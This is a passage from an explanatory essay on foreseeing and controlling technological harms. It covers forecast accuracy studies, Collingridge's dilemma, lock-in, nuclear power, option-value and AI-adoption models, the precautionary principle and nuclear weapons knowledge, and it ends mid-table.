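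Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used the same rule on 435 forecasts from 1964 to 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, on subjects that ranged from space technology to population. About 35% succeeded, and the time horizon made almost no difference:

- 34% for forecasts of ten years
- 33% for 11 to 20 years
- 36% for more than 20 years

The forecasting method seemed to matter more. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for computer models and 16% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the low score may reflect one bad study. It predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, which is such a weapon, had been in use since 1942.

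Open Philanthropy, which funded Mullins's study, advises against drawing any major conclusions from it. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists the problems with this kind of research. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and they could raise their scores by predicting what was already obvious. Mullins's study also treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, though many were not.

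Other researchers have reported much better results. Albright (2002) looked at predictions that experts had made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, but fewer than half were right in every other field. He thought predictions on computers and communication did better because computing power and its cost were already following steady trends in 1967.

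Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, a dozen of them from an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. A panel of army scientists gave the 81 predictions an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour 0.65. The marking was generous, because the panel gave partial credit and counted a technology as having arrived once someone had built and tested it, whether or not any army used it.

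Because the rules differed so much, success rates of 14% in one study and 76% in another are weak evidence of who forecast better. Kott and Perconti point out that they did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted. More importantly for side effects, a forecaster can be right about a technology without foreseeing its harms. Someone who predicted in 1925 that most American petrol would contain lead by 1940 would have been scored as correct in these studies without considering what the lead would do to children.

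### An office for looking ahead

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early indications of the probable good and bad effects of technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Over the office's 23 years, congressional committees requested studies, and the staff described what might happen and what Congress could do about it, without recommending a choice.

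The Office of Technology Assessment produced nearly 800 reports, on subjects from energy to medicine. The reports only occasionally had a clear effect on what Congress did, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. In 1979, for instance, the office reported on the danger that routine antibiotics in animal feed would breed resistant bacteria, and set out ways to restrict the drugs' use. It published another report on resistant bacteria in September 1995, the month it closed. American regulators did not end the use of medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster until 2017.

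Congress's Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995. A new Republican majority wanted a smaller government, and closing the office saved $22 million a year and cut about 200 jobs, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Supporters of the closure said that other agencies could do the work. Some Republicans disagreed, including Congressman Amo Houghton, who paid tribute to the staff in *In Memoriam* the day before they left. Since 2002, Congress has rebuilt part of the office's work within its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office. Several European parliaments have their own technology assessment offices.

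The OTA's foresight is hard to judge because its reports described possibilities and options, and few made predictions that could later be checked. The livestock report suggests that a lack of foresight was often not the obstacle. Congress had a clear account of the problem in 1979, and so did the drug companies and farmers who wanted to keep using antibiotics.

### Asking AI researchers, and asking AI

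In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required researchers to add a statement to each paper about its wider effects, good and bad. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed 300 of these statements. The harms that researchers named included biased decisions, loss of privacy, lost jobs and damage to the environment, all of which people were already discussing. Some statements were much more specific than others. In 2021 the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist.

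"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, listed misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the likely misuses. All of these have since occurred. The paper did not discuss emotional dependence on chatbots, which has since led to lawsuits. Misuse is perhaps easier to foresee than how millions of ordinary users will change their habits, because one only has to ask what a dishonest person would want.

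Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists for a study published in 2023. The scientists generally thought it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but they rarely did so, partly because they had no set method and their careers depended on publishing quickly.

Language models can now do some of the work of foreseeing harms. Pooja Rao and colleagues (2025) looked at model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their AI models. Only 14% mentioned any risks, and almost all of those used wording copied from a few other cards. The team built RiskRAG, a tool that searches 450,000 model cards and 600 reports of real incidents and uses a language model to draft a list of risks for a particular use. Developers preferred its reports to ordinary model cards in a test with 50 participants. In an earlier project, Mowafak Allaham and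 colleagues trained a small language model on harms reported by news outlets in 30 countries. It listed kinds of harm that GPT-4, a much larger model, had left out.

These tools draw on harms that people have already reported, so they can help developers avoid repeating old mistakes. It is less clear whether they can find a new kind of harm. They also make it very easy to produce warnings. In the example of the 1,000 products, a language model that warned about every product would catch all 100 harmful ones, but its warnings would be uninformative, because a product with a warning would still have a 10% chance of being harmful. A long list of risks is useful only if someone can say which ones are likely, and the studies of RiskRAG and the news-trained model did not test that.

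AI systems have become very good at estimating how likely events are, at least over short periods. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

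Success in forecasting contests doesn't show that AI could foresee the side effects of a technology over decades. In a contest, someone else writes the questions and decides how to settle them. Nobody in 1930 would have thought to ask whether a refrigerator fluid would thin the ozone layer, so even the best forecaster would have had no occasion to answer. A forecaster can do well over three months by knowing the news and how often similar things have happened before, because most laws, prices and habits stay much the same in that time. Over thirty years they all change, partly in response to the technology itself. Forecasters in a contest also find out within months where they went wrong and can correct their methods, whereas anyone who made a thirty-year forecast today would have to wait until 2056.

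There is a little evidence on how forecasting accuracy declines with time. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run from 2011 to 2015, asked mostly about events one to six months away. Open Philanthropy describes unpublished results from the tournament's longer questions. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. The best participants, known as superforecasters, did much better than chance and were about as accurate as they were four months before closing. Their skill may therefore fade slowly, but the data only extend to about a year.

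In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked experts to forecast events up to 25 years away, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2023. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects. However, the researchers chose the questions, so the experts only had to judge how likely each event was, not think of it themselves.

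## Why is a technology harder to withdraw once it is widely used?

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people who wait for a technology to cause harm may be too late to change or withdraw it. Early on, they could usually change it easily, but they know too little about the harm it will cause to justify doing so. Once they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

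Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. His example was the car, as *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts. In 1908 people could still have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted what they would do to city air. Today everyone can see the problems, but millions of people live and work in places they can reach only by car.

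### How dependence builds up

Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment. It often begins when other equipment has to fit the technology. More than half of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, because the engineer George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway of that width. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, most engineers have since preferred a wider track. None of the original equipment is still in use, but new trains and track have to fit those already in place. Spain, whose track is wider than France's, has put off converting it, which would cost an estimated $5 billion.

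Money already spent has a similar but less lasting effect. Suppose an old factory costs £40 million a year to run, while a cleaner one would cost £30 million a year to run plus £20 million a year in loan payments. The owner will keep the old factory until it wears out, even if nobody would build one like it today.

People also learn skills, as typists do with a keyboard, and they organise to defend their income. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. The people who benefit therefore have more reason to lobby, and they may also employ most of the experts. Collingridge was concerned that a few experts can dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after a researcher whose work on lead was funded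 by industry.

Several of these obstacles kept Britain's railways using small, outdated coal wagons until after the Second World War. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. The change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

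### How a small lead can decide a market

The economist Brian Arthur showed that a technology can become entrenched by luck. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer A while half prefer B.

Suppose that buyers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 6, that the other buyers have the opposite values, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, a buyer who prefers A will nevertheless choose B when

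6 + *b* > 10 + *a*, which means *b* − *a* > 4

While neither technology leads by more than four buyers, everyone chooses their own favourite, and the lead changes at random, as in a coin-tossing game. Once B leads by five, even people who prefer A choose B, so every later buyer adds to B's lead and A can't catch up. The same happens in reverse if A gets ahead by five. Each technology has an equal chance of winning, and on average it takes 25 buyers to decide the winner. One time in sixteen, the first five buyers all have the same preference and decide it themselves.

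The model also shows why acting late costs more. When B leads by five, a buyer who naturally prefers A gains only 1 by choosing B, so a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade that buyer to choose A. After another hundred buyers choose B, it leads by 105 and the subsidy would have to exceed 101. Arthur's published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily change the outcome.

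In this example neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur gave another in which all buyers have the same tastes and still end up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B's value rises three times as fast with each adoption. Every buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, so B is never adopted and never improves. If they had all chosen B, it would have matched A's value at thirty adoptions, and after ninety it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A.

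Arthur assumed that a technology keeps improving with every adoption. If the improvements run out, he noted, both technologies can survive.

### Do markets really choose badly?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that markets rarely get stuck with a worse technology when people know of a better one and could profitably switch. If a technology will eventually be worth more than its rival, its owner can sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a mistake is avoidable only if somebody knows which technology is better and yet fails to profit from knowing it. If nobody could have known, people may regret the choice, but Liebowitz and Margolis don't consider it a market failure.

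Liebowitz and Margolis's best evidence is the contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost two years' start in the United States, but VHS outsold it within months of launching there in 1977, because VHS tapes ran for four hours and Betamax tapes for only two. Many people believed instead that Betamax was better and that VHS won through an early lead. Liebowitz and Margolis also re-examined the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David had presented as a clear case of lock-in. They found that the experiments favouring its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

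Puffert accepts much of this but replies that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight, so the fact that nobody could have corrected them at the time proves little. The coal wagons are also a strong case of inefficiency, though nobody has shown that reforming the law and wagon ownership sooner would have been worth the cost. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves limit their claim to private markets and say that less is known about choices made elsewhere.

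Their argument is weaker still when applied to harmful side effects. A company has reason to promote a technology that is better for its customers, but not one that is better only for people who live downwind. Drivers got what they wanted from leaded petrol, while much of the harm fell on children. Side effects also often come to light only after a technology has spread, and Liebowitz and Margolis do not count regret over a choice as a market failure if the problem was unknown when the choice was made. So even if markets seldom get stuck with products that customers dislike, they may often get stuck with products that harm other people.

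Pesticides can become harder to withdraw as more farms use them. Some farmers rely partly on insects that eat pests, but pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field can kill those insects. Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby found in 1996 that farmers therefore had reason to use the same method as their neighbours. Where many farms lie close together, persuading everyone to stop spraying is often too difficult. Some regions did change methods after pests became resistant to the chemicals.

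### Collingridge's remedy

Writers who cite the dilemma often leave out most of Collingridge's answer to it, according to Genus and Stirling. He thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem. He wanted people to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. His advice comes down to four rules:

- **Keep options open.** Develop several technologies, so that nobody has to rely on one.
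- **Prefer small units.** People can add or abandon them a few at a time, and each mistake costs less.
- **Tolerate error.** Choose a technology that will still work reasonably well if the assumptions behind it prove wrong.
- **Limit dependence.** Avoid technologies that need expensive, specialised infrastructure, and keep watching those that have already spread.

Collingridge also warned of a "hedging circle." Electricity planners overestimate future demand to be safe and build large power stations to meet it. Customers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast comes true and seems to justify building more.

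Small plants can be cheaper on average than one large plant, even if they cost more per unit of power, because a region can stop building them when it has enough. Suppose a region will need either ten units of power or only five. One large plant would supply all ten and cost £100 million. Small plants would cost £12 million per unit, or £120 million for ten, but the region could stop after five and spend £60 million. If *p* is the chance that it needs only five, the small plants cost 120 − 60*p* million pounds on average, which is less than the large plant if *p* is more than one third.

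The calculation also illustrates Croy's main objection. Flexibility costs extra, and nobody can say whether it is worth it without estimating *p*, the kind of prediction Collingridge had given up on. Economists who model when to delay a technology face the same difficulty. Croy suggests a more modest rule that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. This seems right, since it requires much less foresight than choosing one option and keeps an alternative available.

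Small technologies can also be hard to withdraw. Cars are small and cheap compared with power stations, but they depend on roads, filling stations and the layout of whole cities. Small technologies also spread to many owners. Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model, for example, so nobody can recall every copy. Limiting dependence on a technology therefore matters more than keeping each unit small.

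Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that people who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly might stop developing new technologies. They also question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge separated an early stage from a late one without saying exactly where the line fell. He treated the relevant knowledge as prediction of consequences, and he pictured control as something outsiders, such as governments, impose on a technology.

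Liebert and Schmidt answer that much research now has a practical purpose from the start. People can debate that purpose before any consequences appear, and the researchers themselves can change direction. This would help when the harm follows from the purpose, as with a new weapon, but it would not have helped with CFCs, which were developed to make refrigerators safer.

Parson shows that governments have often managed technological risks well despite the dilemma. A new technology may pose a familiar danger. If a new engine emits a familiar pollutant, for example, regulators already know what to measure and what harm to expect. Advocates of control often lose the early political fights, then win as the pollution grows and engineers show that they can reduce it cheaply. Parson counts this as a success only if nature can withstand the delay.

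Control has been slower and more contentious when a technology caused harm in a way scientists had not known about, as with CFCs, or when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, as with smartphones. The dilemma therefore describes many of the worst surprises well, though it is a poor guide to new sources of a familiar pollutant such as soot.

### Nuclear power

Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma especially clearly, and large reactors break all four of his rules. Builders started work on the French reactor Flamanville 3 in 2007 and planned to finish in 2012. It first supplied electricity in December 2024, and the project cost about four times the original estimate. An owner who changes plans halfway through has spent billions and has no electricity to sell. Reactors also need specialised fuel plants and somewhere to put the waste. Bergen adds that governments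 tend to make nuclear decisions centrally, with advice from a small group of experts committed to the technology.

The choice of reactor design may be a case of lock-in. Most nuclear plants use ordinary water to cool the reactor, a design that engineers adapted from submarines. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the United States rushed it into civilian power plants to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for new plants, even though other designs might have been better with equal development. Nobody can confirm that they would have been, because no other design received as much development.

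Collingridge's rules don't account for one advantage of large nuclear plants, which is that inspectors can watch them closely. There are few of them, trained staff run them, and nearly everyone agrees that they need strict controls. Parson considers their safety record a success. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and the United Nations estimated around 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

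Parson estimates that the 2011 Fukushima accident caused roughly zero radiation deaths among the public and about fifty deaths from the evacuation. The evacuation figure now looks much too low. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident, and many of those who died had left their homes because of the radiation.

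Germany had 17 working nuclear reactors in early 2011 and closed the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures after Fukushima had cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and their pollution killed people. The cost would have been lower if Germany had first built enough clean power to replace the reactors. France would find it much harder to withdraw nuclear power because it gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants.

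Closing a reactor also does not remove the waste it has already produced. The most dangerous waste stays hazardous for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on how the country processes its fuel. The United States has about 90,000 tonnes of used fuel and no permanent place to put it. Most experts favour burying such waste deep underground, and Finland has built a repository to do this.

Collingridge's question also applies to burying nuclear waste. Engineers can design a repository so that later generations can remove the waste if it leaks or if someone finds a better treatment. But such a repository needs guards and upkeep, and thieves or a hostile government might open it too. Permanently sealing it removes the need for guards and upkeep but makes any design mistake much harder to correct. Bergen therefore treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A country can shut its reactors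 within years and keep its waste retrievable for some generations, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will look after the waste for as long as it remains dangerous.

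## Should adoption be slowed while the harms are uncertain?

Collingridge advised people to keep their options open while a technology is young, and economists have tried to work out the value of doing so. In their models, slowing adoption is better when a mistake would be hard to undo and people would discover it during the delay. If people can discover the harm only by using the technology, the case for delay is much weaker, and faster adoption is sometimes better.

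### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road through the forests around Paris and found that planners who replace uncertain values with averages take irreversible steps too often.

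Suppose a town can drain a marsh for farmland, but nobody could restore it afterwards. The farmland would be worth £6 million this decade and £6 million the next. Left alone, the marsh is worth £3 million this decade. Next decade it will be worth £14 million if it turns out to protect the town from floods and £1 million if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

On average, keeping the marsh for good is worth 3 + 7.5 = £10.5 million, and draining it is worth £12 million, so an ordinary analysis says to drain it. But the town could also wait ten years, find out about the floods and then decide:

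3 + ½ × 14 + ½ × 6 = £13 million

Waiting is therefore the best choice. The chance to learn adds £2.5 million to the value of keeping the marsh, and this is its option value. (Arrow and Fisher's term was "quasi-option value", because economists already used "option value" for something else.)

Option value does not always justify waiting. If the farmland were worth £7 million a decade, draining at once would bring in £14 million and waiting only £13.5 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility should be weighed against a project's benefits and does not rule the project out.

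The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting also has no option value if it reveals nothing. Waiting can have irreversible effects of its own. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it could not recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary factors such as the forests' value to the rest of the world.

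### If time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. Sectors that had adopted it would then want to switch back, but some could not. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

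A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (d − α)Qₙ ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

where

- Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and gₒ and gₙ are their yearly growth rates;
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, so that αQₙ is what the sector would produce with it;
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming;
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is coming;
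- η is the probability that the sector could not switch back;
- d is the damage per unit of the new technology's quality, which the model assumes is at least as large as α;
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side, the precautionary term, multiplies the yearly chance of a disaster (μλ) by the chance of being stuck (η) and by the loss from being stuck, which is the lost output of the old technology plus the damage in excess of what the new one produces. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g into its value today. If the sector can always switch back, η is zero, so the right side is zero and the sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one.

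Faster growth raises both sides of the comparison, but it can raise the precautionary term more because the damage grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of a yearly loss is about 71 times its first-year amount if the loss grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the sectors could not switch back, and people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, then after thirty years a sector where the damage would be twice the output would gain 20% of what the old technology produces by switching. This is more than the precautionary term of 18%, so the sector should adopt. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the gain would be 72%, but the precautionary term would be 120%, so the sector should wait.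 Full adoption across all sectors should take about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one.

Those dates depend heavily on the assumptions. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the same equation gives about 36 years at the slower growth rate and 32 at the faster one, which reverses the order. The paper limits the result to technologies that could do great damage, and even for those it holds only after some date. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth always favours faster adoption. The 20% is rough too, at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model is therefore stronger evidence that rapid progress can be a reason for caution than it is for waiting any particular number of years.

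Private companies would adopt the technology sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of any damage. A tax could correct this if the government knew enough to set a different rate for each sector. If it didn't, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looked unlikely.

### If only use reveals the harm

In this model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann had already noted that this is not always true. An oil company learns by drilling whether there is oil under the seabed, so it has a reason to drill at least one well. They thought environmental harms were usually different, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down.

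Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that many of AI's harms can be discovered only after wide adoption. Laboratory tests may show what an AI system does directly, but not how students or voters will change their behaviour once everyone has it. If so, delaying adoption would not help regulators learn about those harms.

His model has two periods. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that a harmful technology also does harm of 3, for a net loss of 2. Gains and losses in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. The technology has a 30% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

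If everyone adopts at once and the technology is safe, they gain 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it is harmful, they lose 2, find out, and stop. On average they gain

0.7 × 1.9 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.73

If they cannot stop, they lose another 1.8 in the second period, and the average gain falls to 0.19. Partial adoption then does better. If a share *x* adopts in the first period, the average gain is

0.1 × (*x* + 0.9) + 0.54 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

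The last part is the value of learning. It depends on *x*, the chance of discovering the harm, and on 1 − *x*, the share of the economy that can still stay out. The total is highest when *x* is about 0.59.

| Adoption in the first period | Average gain if adoption can be undone | Average gain if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **59%** | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| **All** | 0.73 | 0.19 |

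With these numbers, full adoption is best up to a 49% chance of harm if it can be undone, and up to 21% if it cannot. Writing *b* for the benefit, *d* for the harm and δ for the discount factor of 0.9, the limits are

(1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*) = 1.9 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 49%

*b* ÷ (*d* + δ(*d* − *b*)) = 1 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 21%

Gans's January 2024 draft misprints the first limit with a minus sign in the denominator, but its equations give a plus sign. If adoption cannot be undone, partial adoption remains best up to about 37%. Above 33%, the technology does more harm than good on average, so the only reason to adopt any of it is to learn.

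Laboratory tests can make it better to wait if adoption can't be undone. Suppose tests would detect a real harm half the time before anyone used the technology, and use revealed nothing further. Waiting for the tests would then be worth 0.36, compared with 0.19 for adopting at once, and waiting is better whenever the tests would detect more than about 19% of real harms. If adoption could be undone, there would still be no reason to wait, because people could use the technology while the tests went on.

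Gans and Acemoglu therefore disagree mainly about where harms show up, and past cases support both. Hosokawa's experiment on cat 400 identified the poison at Minamata, and Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs from chemistry. But no laboratory experiment could have measured how Facebook would affect students who compared themselves with their classmates.

One weakness of Gans's argument in such cases is his assumption that full use will certainly reveal the harm within one period. Americans burned leaded petrol for more than fifty years before Needleman linked ordinary exposure to lower test scores. If full use revealed a real harm only one time in four, the 49% limit would fall to 36%, close to the 33% that applies when people learn nothing.

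Adopting a technology quickly can also make its harms harder to detect, because it leaves no control group like the colleges still waiting for Facebook. By the time anyone finds the harm, the technology may also be so entrenched that it is hard to give up. Small trials avoid much of this, and *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more of them instead of a pause.

### Speed limits and trial releases

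Several papers from 2026 look for rules that work when people learn about a technology's harms both as time passes and as they use it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who knows less than the company developing a technology. The company takes more risk than society would like, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by capping how far the company can expand the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

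The cap does not need a matching minimum, because if a company that likes risk chooses to go slower than the rules allow, it probably has information that makes waiting worthwhile for everyone else too. The proof does not cover how to measure the scale of an AI system or who should set the cap.

A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo also say that this call looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm. But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives.

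Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a trial with a limited number of users whenever the possible harm to others is uncertain enough. The regulator would then approve the product for everyone or withdraw it. They prefer this to taxes because developers tend to be more optimistic than regulators, and a tax on harm will not deter a developer who expects none. The regulator could instead tax expected harm in advance and charge optimists more, but then optimists would pretend to be pessimists.

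They cite a recent example of such a trial, in which the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to selected users in April 2026, partly to learn about its risks before a wider release.

Trials are poor at finding harms that develop slowly, as the committee that studied leaded petrol in 1925 admitted about its own work. A trial also has to be reversible, and the release of an open-weight model is hard to reverse.

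Faster progress can strengthen the case for trials even for a single business. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding whether to install an AI system. If the firm expects much better systems soon, and the one it installs now would be hard to upgrade, it should delay full deployment but start a small pilot, as long as what it learns from the pilot will still be useful later.

Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. In the main scenario, safety researchers would need at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power to make the final model safe enough, and the schedule allows 30 months. If their research were half as productive, they would need about 34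 months, and the company could not meet both limits.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's figures come from one forecasting group's judgments. The model does show that a pause removes only part of the danger. Nobody develops a more dangerous system during the pause, but the systems already in use can still do harm.

### The precautionary principle

Governments usually justify limits on uncertain dangers with the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak one. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but governments still decide how much to do.

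European courts apply a similar test, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges countries to regulate AI. A government may restrict a product even if studies cannot establish whether a risk exists, provided that the possible harm to public health is real and the restriction is objective and does not discriminate.

The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponents of an activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners called for this shift in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. On the strictest reading, nobody may introduce a technology until they have shown that it is safe.

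Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Approving a new drug may expose patients to unknown side effects, but holding it back may let patients die of the disease. Germany exchanged one danger for another when it closed its nuclear plants. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice the dangers of the new technology and overlook those of doing without it.

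The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle against this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), arguing that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a certain amount of evidence is enough to act against a pesticide, the same amount of evidence that a ban would cause a famine is enough to reject the ban. This removes the contradiction, but regulators then have to compare the dangers on both sides, which is much of what Sunstein wanted.

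Sunstein also proposed narrower rules. He argued that where harm would be irreversible, governments should pay extra to keep their options open, as the town does when it leaves the marsh alone for ten years. Where harm could be catastrophic, they should give it more weight than its probability alone suggests. They should go further and simply avoid the worst possible outcome only if nobody can estimate the probabilities and the precaution does not cost too much. Since precautions can also do irreversible harm, governments should apply the same rules to them.

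These rules would probably have delayed leaded petrol in 1925, because experts had already warned of lasting harm and, with ethanol as an alternative, fairly little would have been lost by waiting. They would have allowed CFC-12 in 1930, because a precautionary rule only covers harms that somebody has thought of, and nobody had yet thought of the harm CFC-12 would do.

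## Can a dangerous technology be uninvented?

Once people know how to make a technology, it is too late for precaution, and many writers assume that this knowledge will never be lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back, and a group of American defence scholars likened the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire. If they are right, governments can withdraw a dangerous technology but cannot uninvent it.

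The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disagreed. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they stay upright. A tacit skill lasts only as long as people practise it and teach it to others. If designing nuclear weapons takes such skill, and everyone stopped for perhaps two generations, the last people who had it would die without passing it on. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, even if they had the old documents.

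### Plans that were not enough

Many physicists in 1942 thought a bomb would be easy to design once factories had produced the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom were working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

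The Soviet Union started with much better guidance. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test at the Trinity site. Stalin gave the work top priority, and its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, chose to copy the American bomb because he thought it safer than using his team's own design. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton said later that his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

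Britain had experienced people as well as plans. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them helped write a manual from memory. In 1944 planners had expected atomic research, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The work took five years, and the bomb Britain tested differed from the one it had set out to copy.

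| Programme | Start | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 1942 | 1945 | None |
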